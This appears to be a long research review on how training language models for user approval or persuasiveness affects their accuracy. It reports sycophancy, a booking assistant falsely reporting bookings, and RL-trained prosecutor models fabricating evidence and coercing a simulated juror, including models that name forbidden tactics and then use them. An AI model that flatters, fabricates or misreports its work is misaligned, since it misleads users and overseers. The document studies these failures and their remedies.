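People usually blame preference training for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The researchers tested every copy for how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

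After learning from example answers but before any preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

| Model | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
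| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models better at standing by a correct answer. The largest late increase in any of the tests was in OLMo's tendency to echo opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This increase is hard to attribute to human approval because it came after preference training had finished, in a stage that rewarded automatically verified answers.

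This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' equation, in which preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. But it means that sycophancy in a finished model is poor evidence that training on approval caused it. The three models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the study can't show what training on live users' ratings would have done.

Current commercial models remain sycophantic, though the degree varies by test. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong or different answer. Without instructions on whether to prioritise accuracy or agreement, the model's accuracy under this pressure was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised it to 81.9%, and instructions to agree with the user cut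 it to 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people use these versions, and a milder agreeable one, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. People rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the one that gave in almost every time. A developer who went by these ratings would reject the most accurate version and have no reason to avoid the least accurate one. But the participants were discussing opinions and emails, so they saw few of the factual errors that the test had measured. They may also have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy.

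A larger study, published in *Science* in March 2026, found a similar preference. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 models' replies to requests for personal advice with people's replies. The models endorsed the user's behaviour 49 percentage points more often than people did, according to Lee's Korean article about the study, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026). In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

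Rates in everyday use can be much lower. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Such subjects often have no ground truth, so these figures measure failure to push back more than inaccuracy.

No single figure can describe how sycophantic a model is. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark of whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social flattery.

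### Which kind of approval does the most damage

The best evidence that training on approval harms accuracy comes from training on users' immediate satisfaction, where users rate an answer before they can find out whether it was true. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, this training made the assistant's claims much less accurate. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to report bookings that didn't exist. In both cases the model had correct information that the user lacked, and truthful answers received less approval. *RLHS* (2026) also supports this. On tests that included TruthfulQA, models trained on simulated ratings given with hindsight did consistently better than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

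These experiments used simulated users and mostly small models, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. The GPT-4o update reached a huge number of real users, but there are no published accuracy figures from which to estimate the effect.

The case against paid raters is much weaker. The strongest experiment supporting it relied partly on a reward model that wasn't given the evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on raters' preferences made answers more truthful. Raters are biased towards confidence, length and agreement, so the risk is real, particularly on subjects they can't check. But a developer who gives raters the source text and enough time to read it has good reason to expect approval and accuracy to rise together, at least at first.

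## Choosing replies for persuasiveness with human audiences

Developers can also score text by its persuasive effect, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is right. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them talk to a model that argues for it, and then ask again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They also fact-checked the models' claims, so the study can show how selecting for persuasiveness affects accuracy.

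Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the positions had no ground truth, so accuracy here refers to the factual claims the model made during the conversation. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of it with web search scored the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of them did. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the scores for other models are less certain.

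### The best of twelve replies

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations. It learned to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's view would shift. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted shift. This method is called best-of-*n*. Choosing one reply from 12 moves the output by about 1.6 nats of KL divergence, which adds up to about 11 nats over an average conversation of seven turns.

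The team compared this with training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They tried both methods on two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
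| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (may be chance) | +4.89 points |

Without either method, the open models shifted people's views by 7.3 points, so the reward model made them nearly a third more persuasive. It raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The loss of accuracy was small, but Goodhart's law gives reason to expect one, since nothing in the reward model's training favoured true claims over false ones.

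Imitation, by contrast, made the models more accurate but no more persuasive. This is a little surprising, since the examples were conversations that had persuaded people. GPT-4o probably produced many of them, and the open models may have learned to be accurate from it without learning to be persuasive.

With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar to one another for best-of-*n* to achieve much.

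OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference than any of this. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be about the same size, so the cause is presumably a change in the later stages of training. OpenAI hasn't published enough about those stages for outsiders to tell whether it was rewarding something close to persuasiveness.

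Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models identical conversational training, so the models differed mainly in size and the amount of computing used to train them. Persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing, and the larger models were also more accurate. The abstract's statement that methods which raised persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy" applies to prompting and training, not to making a model more capable.

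### Running short of good facts

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight prompts. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to ask about their views and listen before arguing. The information prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, was the most effective. It shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to make moral appeals and to listen first did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the arguments to the person's background and opinions added less than half a point on average.

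The most persuasive prompts also produced the highest *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, but the extra claims were less reliable. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, of which 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

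If we take GPT-4o's figures as 10 and 25 claims, the shorter list contains about 7.8 accurate claims and 2.2 inaccurate ones, and the longer list about 15.5 and 9.5. If the longer list starts with the same kind of claims as the shorter one, only about half of the 15 additional claims were right. A person who had ten minutes to find 25 arguments for a policy would have the same difficulty, starting with the ones they knew well and ending with half-remembered statistics.

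Whether this is a loss depends on the listener. Someone who can tell the true claims from the false ones would be better off with the longer list, which has twice as many true claims, but someone who has to take each claim on trust would be worse off.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, given the language model, prompt, training and personalisation, and then looked at what happened in them.

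| | Average conversation | Maximal persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report slightly different figures in the journal version (22.5 claims, 30.0% inaccurate). In both versions, a maximally persuasive conversation contained about seven times as many inaccurate claims as usual and about three times as many accurate ones.

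Claim density explains only part of the gain. The reward model added just 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The 0.3 rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply exactly here. Still, the reward model must have been selecting replies for other qualities, such as which claims they made or how they worded them.

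### Telling a model to lie

The results so far fit two different explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, perhaps because an invented statistic can be made as striking as needed. In that case, selecting for persuasiveness would select for falsehood. Alternatively, false claims may be no more persuasive than true ones, and may become more common only because the model makes more claims of every kind.

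To test whether inaccuracy makes text more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate was 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all the conditions in their experiments, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims went with more persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

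The instruction to fabricate changed only one claim in forty, so the first test can't show how persuasive a model would be if it lied freely. It does make it unlikely that the model was avoiding powerful falsehoods that it would use if permitted. The second test covers far more conversations, but the conditions it compares also differ in other ways.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

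The *Science* experiments compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all of them used the information prompt for political topics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

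The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance to win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically each held about 10,000 conversations.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
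|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasive effect was not statistically significant.

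The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI with a delay and a word limit to match the debaters. This restricted AI had no lead over the coached debaters and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants found it more human, but they rated it about 12 points lower for how much they had learned and for the strength of its arguments. Their ratings of how far they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much.

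Slowing the AI also changed how much it wrote and how many claims it made, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of claims. Comparing all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments gives more support to claim density. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, the figure was 75%. The number of claims was also a better predictor than the number of words, which suggests that the effect isn't just the preference for length that reward models often have.

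There are only 13 group averages, and the groups differed in much more than the number of claims they made. The coaching figures also imply that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation by the end, yet they did as well as the slowed AI did with 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the debaters should have done worse. People may persuade more with each claim than AI does, and the statistics slightly favour that explanation, but not by enough to be sure.

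It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, and a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. The number of claims may also work as a peripheral cue, meaning that it sways listeners without their weighing each claim. If this last explanation is right, false claims would persuade almost as well as true ones, as long as listeners couldn't tell they were false.

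Judging by their ratings, participants couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. There was a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly linked to persuasion. Participants had a better chance of noticing than most readers do, because they could question the persuader and object, but they couldn't easily have checked 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

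Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the people they competed against, and others were far less accurate. These results therefore don't show that AI persuaders are generally less truthful than human ones.

### Neglected or traded away?

Optimising text for a score can reduce its accuracy in two ways. If false claims score higher than true ones, the optimiser can raise the score by giving up accuracy. If true and false claims score the same, the score does nothing to preserve accuracy, so any change in accuracy depends on what else the optimiser is doing.

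For political persuasion, the evidence suggests that the score ignores accuracy rather than rewarding falsehoods. Telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Imitation training raised accuracy by nearly 5 points without reducing persuasiveness, which would be hard to explain if the models had been relying on falsehoods. The score resembles the one for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, which left out community well-being.

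In their example, though, the omitted quantities fall to nothing, whereas a persuader has no reason to remove true claims, which work as well as false ones. Accuracy falls because a model can state only a limited number of relevant facts correctly, and the score rewards it for adding more claims after those facts run low. The number of claims is probably a fair guide to knowledge in ordinary conversation, where few people make more than a handful. It is a much poorer guide at 25 or 37 claims, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

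If that is right, the damage should depend on how many claims the optimisation encourages and how much accurate information the model can supply. A model that can supply more could make more claims before its accuracy suffered, which fits the finding that larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate. It also means that 2.2 points is not a general estimate of the damage from selecting for persuasion. Choosing among a dozen replies is fairly weak optimisation, and reinforcement learning can go further.

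Neglect is a less convincing explanation when the position is false. A persuader can find plenty of true things to say for or against raising the minimum wage, but far fewer to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. They found no consistent advantage for the truth, but prompting the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the conspiracies. Accuracy makes a persuader less effective when the conclusion is false, so a score based on belief change would reward inaccuracy.

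### Outside a paid study

People in these experiments agreed to the conversation and were paid for it. Even so, most of the effect wore off. In the first set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the second set, the team surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

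Getting people to talk to a language model may be harder than persuading them once they do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. The saving is modest even though generating text costs little, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

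Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in that year's American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it Republican money, yet Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about conversations, since advertisements can't reply to voters and election results have many other causes. A campaign that used chatbots to text voters is more relevant, but only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, as in the experiments, the average shift among the targeted voters would have been less than a fifth of a point. However, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were using such texts to hear from voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

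Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and concludes that their results don't carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks they probably don't, and considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

The best evidence on this is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question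 about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla's participants could be persuaded when they sat down to a debate, but a chatbot that had to wait for the subject to come up made little difference. That may not have happened often, since few people use chatbots to discuss economic policy, and a passing remark leaves less room for evidence than a whole conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into the kind of conversation that persuades people.

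These doubts are about how much people's views change, and they mostly don't affect the findings on accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot to make the case for a policy is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to get, and will see the same mix of accurate and inaccurate claims as the participants did.

But real campaigns may optimise for donations, signatures and votes rather than belief, and AI did well at this too. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The effect did not carry over to a new donation about four and a half months later.

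*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it as finding that effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act politically. A system selected for the signatures it collects might therefore make fewer claims than one selected for changing minds, and depend less on unreliable ones.

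## Training models to persuade simulated audiences

Training a persuader by reinforcement learning requires an audience's reaction to every practice attempt. Paying people for thousands of reactions would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model as the audience and reward the persuader for changing that model's stated belief. This change is a proxy for how people would react, so the persuader may learn tricks that work only on models.

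### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to argue for the prosecution in criminal trials heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. For an earlier study, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had used a language model to split the trial transcripts into separate items of evidence.

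The prosecutor model gets the background to a case and its list of evidence, which the juror can't see, and writes an argument of about 500 words. A larger model plays the juror. It replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. After three rounds, the prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. They used a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and a stubborn one, who started at 10%. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but the reward had no term for honesty.

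The fixed list makes fabrication measurable. In an open debate about the minimum wage, a fact-checker has to check every claim against outside sources. Here, a claim counts as fabricated if it presents a specific fact, such as a named person, object, document or date, that appears in neither the evidence nor the background. Distorting a real item counts as misrepresentation instead, and an unjustified inference counts as neither.

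Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one.

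In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and footage from "a public-house surveillance video", though the case predates surveillance video by decades. It also told the juror that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%. Wei and colleagues call this *belief coercion*, because it dictates the juror's conclusion.

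Both trained models also fabricated substantially more than before training on two tasks they had not been trained on, and the larger model fabricated more than twice as much. In one task, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games for links between 42 persuasion strategies and the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, model and prompt type. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest links, but honest strategies such as logical appeal were also linked to larger shifts in belief. The reward didn't depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could reinforce whichever kind was easier to find.

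This seems to conflict with the human experiments, in which telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. The juror's instructions may explain much of the difference. They stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", and they told the stubborn juror to hold out for specific, well-supported proof. An invented note can meet that demand, and the juror can't ask to see it. The prosecutor also had to fill three long arguments from a limited list, so it could run short of facts, as GPT-4o did in the political conversations.

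### Did the prosecutor know?

Wei and colleagues call fabricated evidence *deception* if the model has the information to recognise that it is false, and *hallucination* if the model mistakes it for part of the record. To separate the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models at each stage whether the claims were true.

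They asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, they gave it the case and the evidence without assigning it a role. In the in-role version, they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the record.

The fabrications became more blatant during training, since later ones were easier to recognise. But given the same claims, later models were worse at recognising fabrications. Models also made more mistakes when playing their role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination.

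The direct questions support this better than the in-role ones. A model that answers "true" in the middle of a trial may have lost track of the evidence, or it may still be helping the prosecution, as training rewarded it for doing. The judge's order to be truthful doesn't rule out the second explanation, since the original instructions also asked for honesty. Even a correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model used the same information when it wrote the claim.

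A further experiment suggests that the prosecutors' fabrications weren't mainly mistakes. Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect fabrications while training them to persuade. Detection became almost perfect, yet the models used nearly as many dishonest strategies per game as before. If the prosecutors had been fabricating mainly because they couldn't tell real evidence from invented evidence, this training should have reduced their dishonesty much more.

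### Guidance, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues also tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden, showing it honest examples, and penalising dishonesty. They scored each method by how many of 11 misaligned strategies appeared per game. These strategies either distort the facts or coerce the juror. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the 4-billion-parameter model and the second for the 8-billion one.

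| Method | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt, before reinforcement learning | −6.2%, −13.8% | |
| Guidance and the model's own honest examples, before reinforcement learning | −19.2%, −27.2% | |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's honest examples, before reinforcement learning | −45.1%, −16.4% | |
| Guidance and a penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
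| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and a penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The gains in the first three rows faded once the models trained on belief alone. They sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning, then used them in the argument anyway. Models that started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples remained somewhat more honest than the others.

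The penalty worked better because it changed the model's reward. It subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. However, persuasiveness improved less with the penalty. Without it, the belief shifts of 0.49 and 0.37 had risen by about 76% and 132%. The best combination reached a trade-off comparable to those of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

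Coercion fell more than distortion did, perhaps partly because the penalty counted kinds of strategy rather than individual claims. A prosecutor that had already invented one witness received no further penalty for inventing five more.

The same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so a prosecutor that learned to hide fabrications from it would have looked honest. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Some of the games came from penalised models, where hidden fabrications would be most likely. But the students saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, and none of the games came from models trained on belief alone, which fabricated the most.

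### Persuasion as the design of information

A persuader can influence a rational listener without lying. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, a sender chooses what information to produce. The receiver knows how the sender chose it and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Their best-known example also involves a prosecutor. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor commissions an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. An investigation that incriminated only the guilty would have led to 30 convictions.

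The theory also implies that information can't change a rational receiver's average belief if the starting belief was accurate, though it can change the belief in individual cases. The judge starts out 30% sure of guilt and ends up 50% sure in 60 of 100 cases and 0% sure in the other 40, which still averages 30%. Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror moved from 10% to about 96% on average. Either 10% was a bad estimate of how many defendants were guilty, which is quite possible because the researchers assigned it, or the juror was too trusting.

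Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to train a sender model with 3 billion parameters. The sender argued for claims taken from human debates, and a fixed receiver model rated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The sender was rewarded according to how far the rating moved towards its side. Over three rounds of argument, the average gain rose from 0.21 points to 0.38. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, gained 1.27 points without this training.

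Cheng and You report that training taught the sender to include more information. They describe the aim as influence without deception, but nothing in the reward enforced that. In the theory, the sender can't falsify the results of the investigation, but a language model can. Their results measure belief change, not the accuracy of the claims. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, which had similar instructions and could be checked against a list, shows what can happen when honesty is assumed but not enforced.

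The choice of receiver affected the sender's gains more than training did. Before training, the small sender gained 0.21 points with a Llama model as receiver, 0.80 with a Qwen model and 1.34 with a Mistral model. Training the sender against the Llama receiver also improved its results with the other two, so it had learned more than the Llama model's particular weaknesses.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

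*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), later accepted for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studied models that compete for an audience. The title refers to an essay about how competition can push everyone into behaviour that nobody wants. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in each case.

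El and Zou trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade a simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini played the audience's 20 characters, who compared two texts and picked one. The characters came from an existing dataset, and the paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each model was trained in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the text that most of the audience preferred. *Text feedback* adds training to predict what the audience members thought about each text.

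In the headline results, modest gains came with large increases in bad behaviour. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "7.5% more engagement" means that the trained model's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of contests. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to rates that were often very low. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs. The table shows selected results, and each row comes from a single run.

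| Task | Model and method | Contests won against the original | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
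| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

With 1,024 test articles, the 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from about 17 posts to 49. The change is real, but the great majority of posts still contained no disinformation by this measure. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check on the untrained model's pitches three times, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this increase could easily be noise. The Llama model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, even though they became more popular.

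"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number in the text that wasn't in the source article. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. This check would miss an invented quotation, and it would count an accurate number as disinformation if the model that wrote the text had learned it elsewhere.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Two models, two methods and five kinds of bad behaviour gave 20 comparisons for each audience. The behaviour became more common in 18 of them with the first audience and in 13 with the second. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose in every comparison with both audiences. With the second audience, election disinformation did not increase on average, although the trained models won votes by a larger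 margin.

Most of the success can't have come from invented numbers. After training, about 3 more of every hundred Qwen posts contained them. Even if each of those posts had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the share of contests won would have risen by about 1.6 points, well short of the actual 7.5-point rise. As with political persuasion, the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of writing livelier text than the main reason the text won.

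### Would people react the same way?

El and Zou tested one of their models on real people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the Llama model trained with text feedback and one from the original. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), nearly the same rate as the simulated shoppers (55.9%). So training on a simulated audience can produce text that people prefer too. But this model's rate of misrepresentation had hardly changed during training, so the test doesn't show whether people reward false claims.

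In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) report less encouraging results. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used as their simulated audience, agreed least with the real posters.

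Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people responded more to new ideas and assertive language, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The poor score may partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to guess what will change a stranger's mind.

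The models agreed with one another much more than with people. This weakens a common defence of simulated audiences, which is to test the trained persuader on models that weren't used in its training. Cheng and You did this, and Wei and colleagues found that their remedies had similar effects with a DeepSeek model as the juror. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that a persuader's skill transferred to unseen models. Such tests rule out tricks that work on a single model, but a trick that exploits a weakness most models share would still pass.

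A simulated audience can match people's final beliefs on average and still fail to predict which text persuades them. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics, then had models simulate each person individually. When the models were given a person's initial belief, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. But the simulated readers changed their minds more often than people did, and by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Training relies on these predictions because it rewards one text over another.

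*DiPS* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations meant to persuade residents to evacuate. Human participants playing the residents agreed to leave about as often overall as the simulated residents had. But for some characters, the persuasion method that worked best on the human participants was different from the one that had worked best in simulation.

One response is to make the simulated audience more varied. Cheng and colleagues, who built the Old Bailey games, used equations from psychology and economics to specify how a juror should update. In one of them, Grether's model, the odds of guilt after seeing the evidence are

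$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha},$$

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the defendant is guilty than if not. Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A juror who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence of strength 9 then moves to 50%. A juror with $\beta = 0.5$, who underreacts to evidence, moves only to 25%. Cheng and colleagues found that small persuaders trained against a mix of such jurors shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian ones. The improvement held when the juror was GPT-5-mini, but that is still a model.

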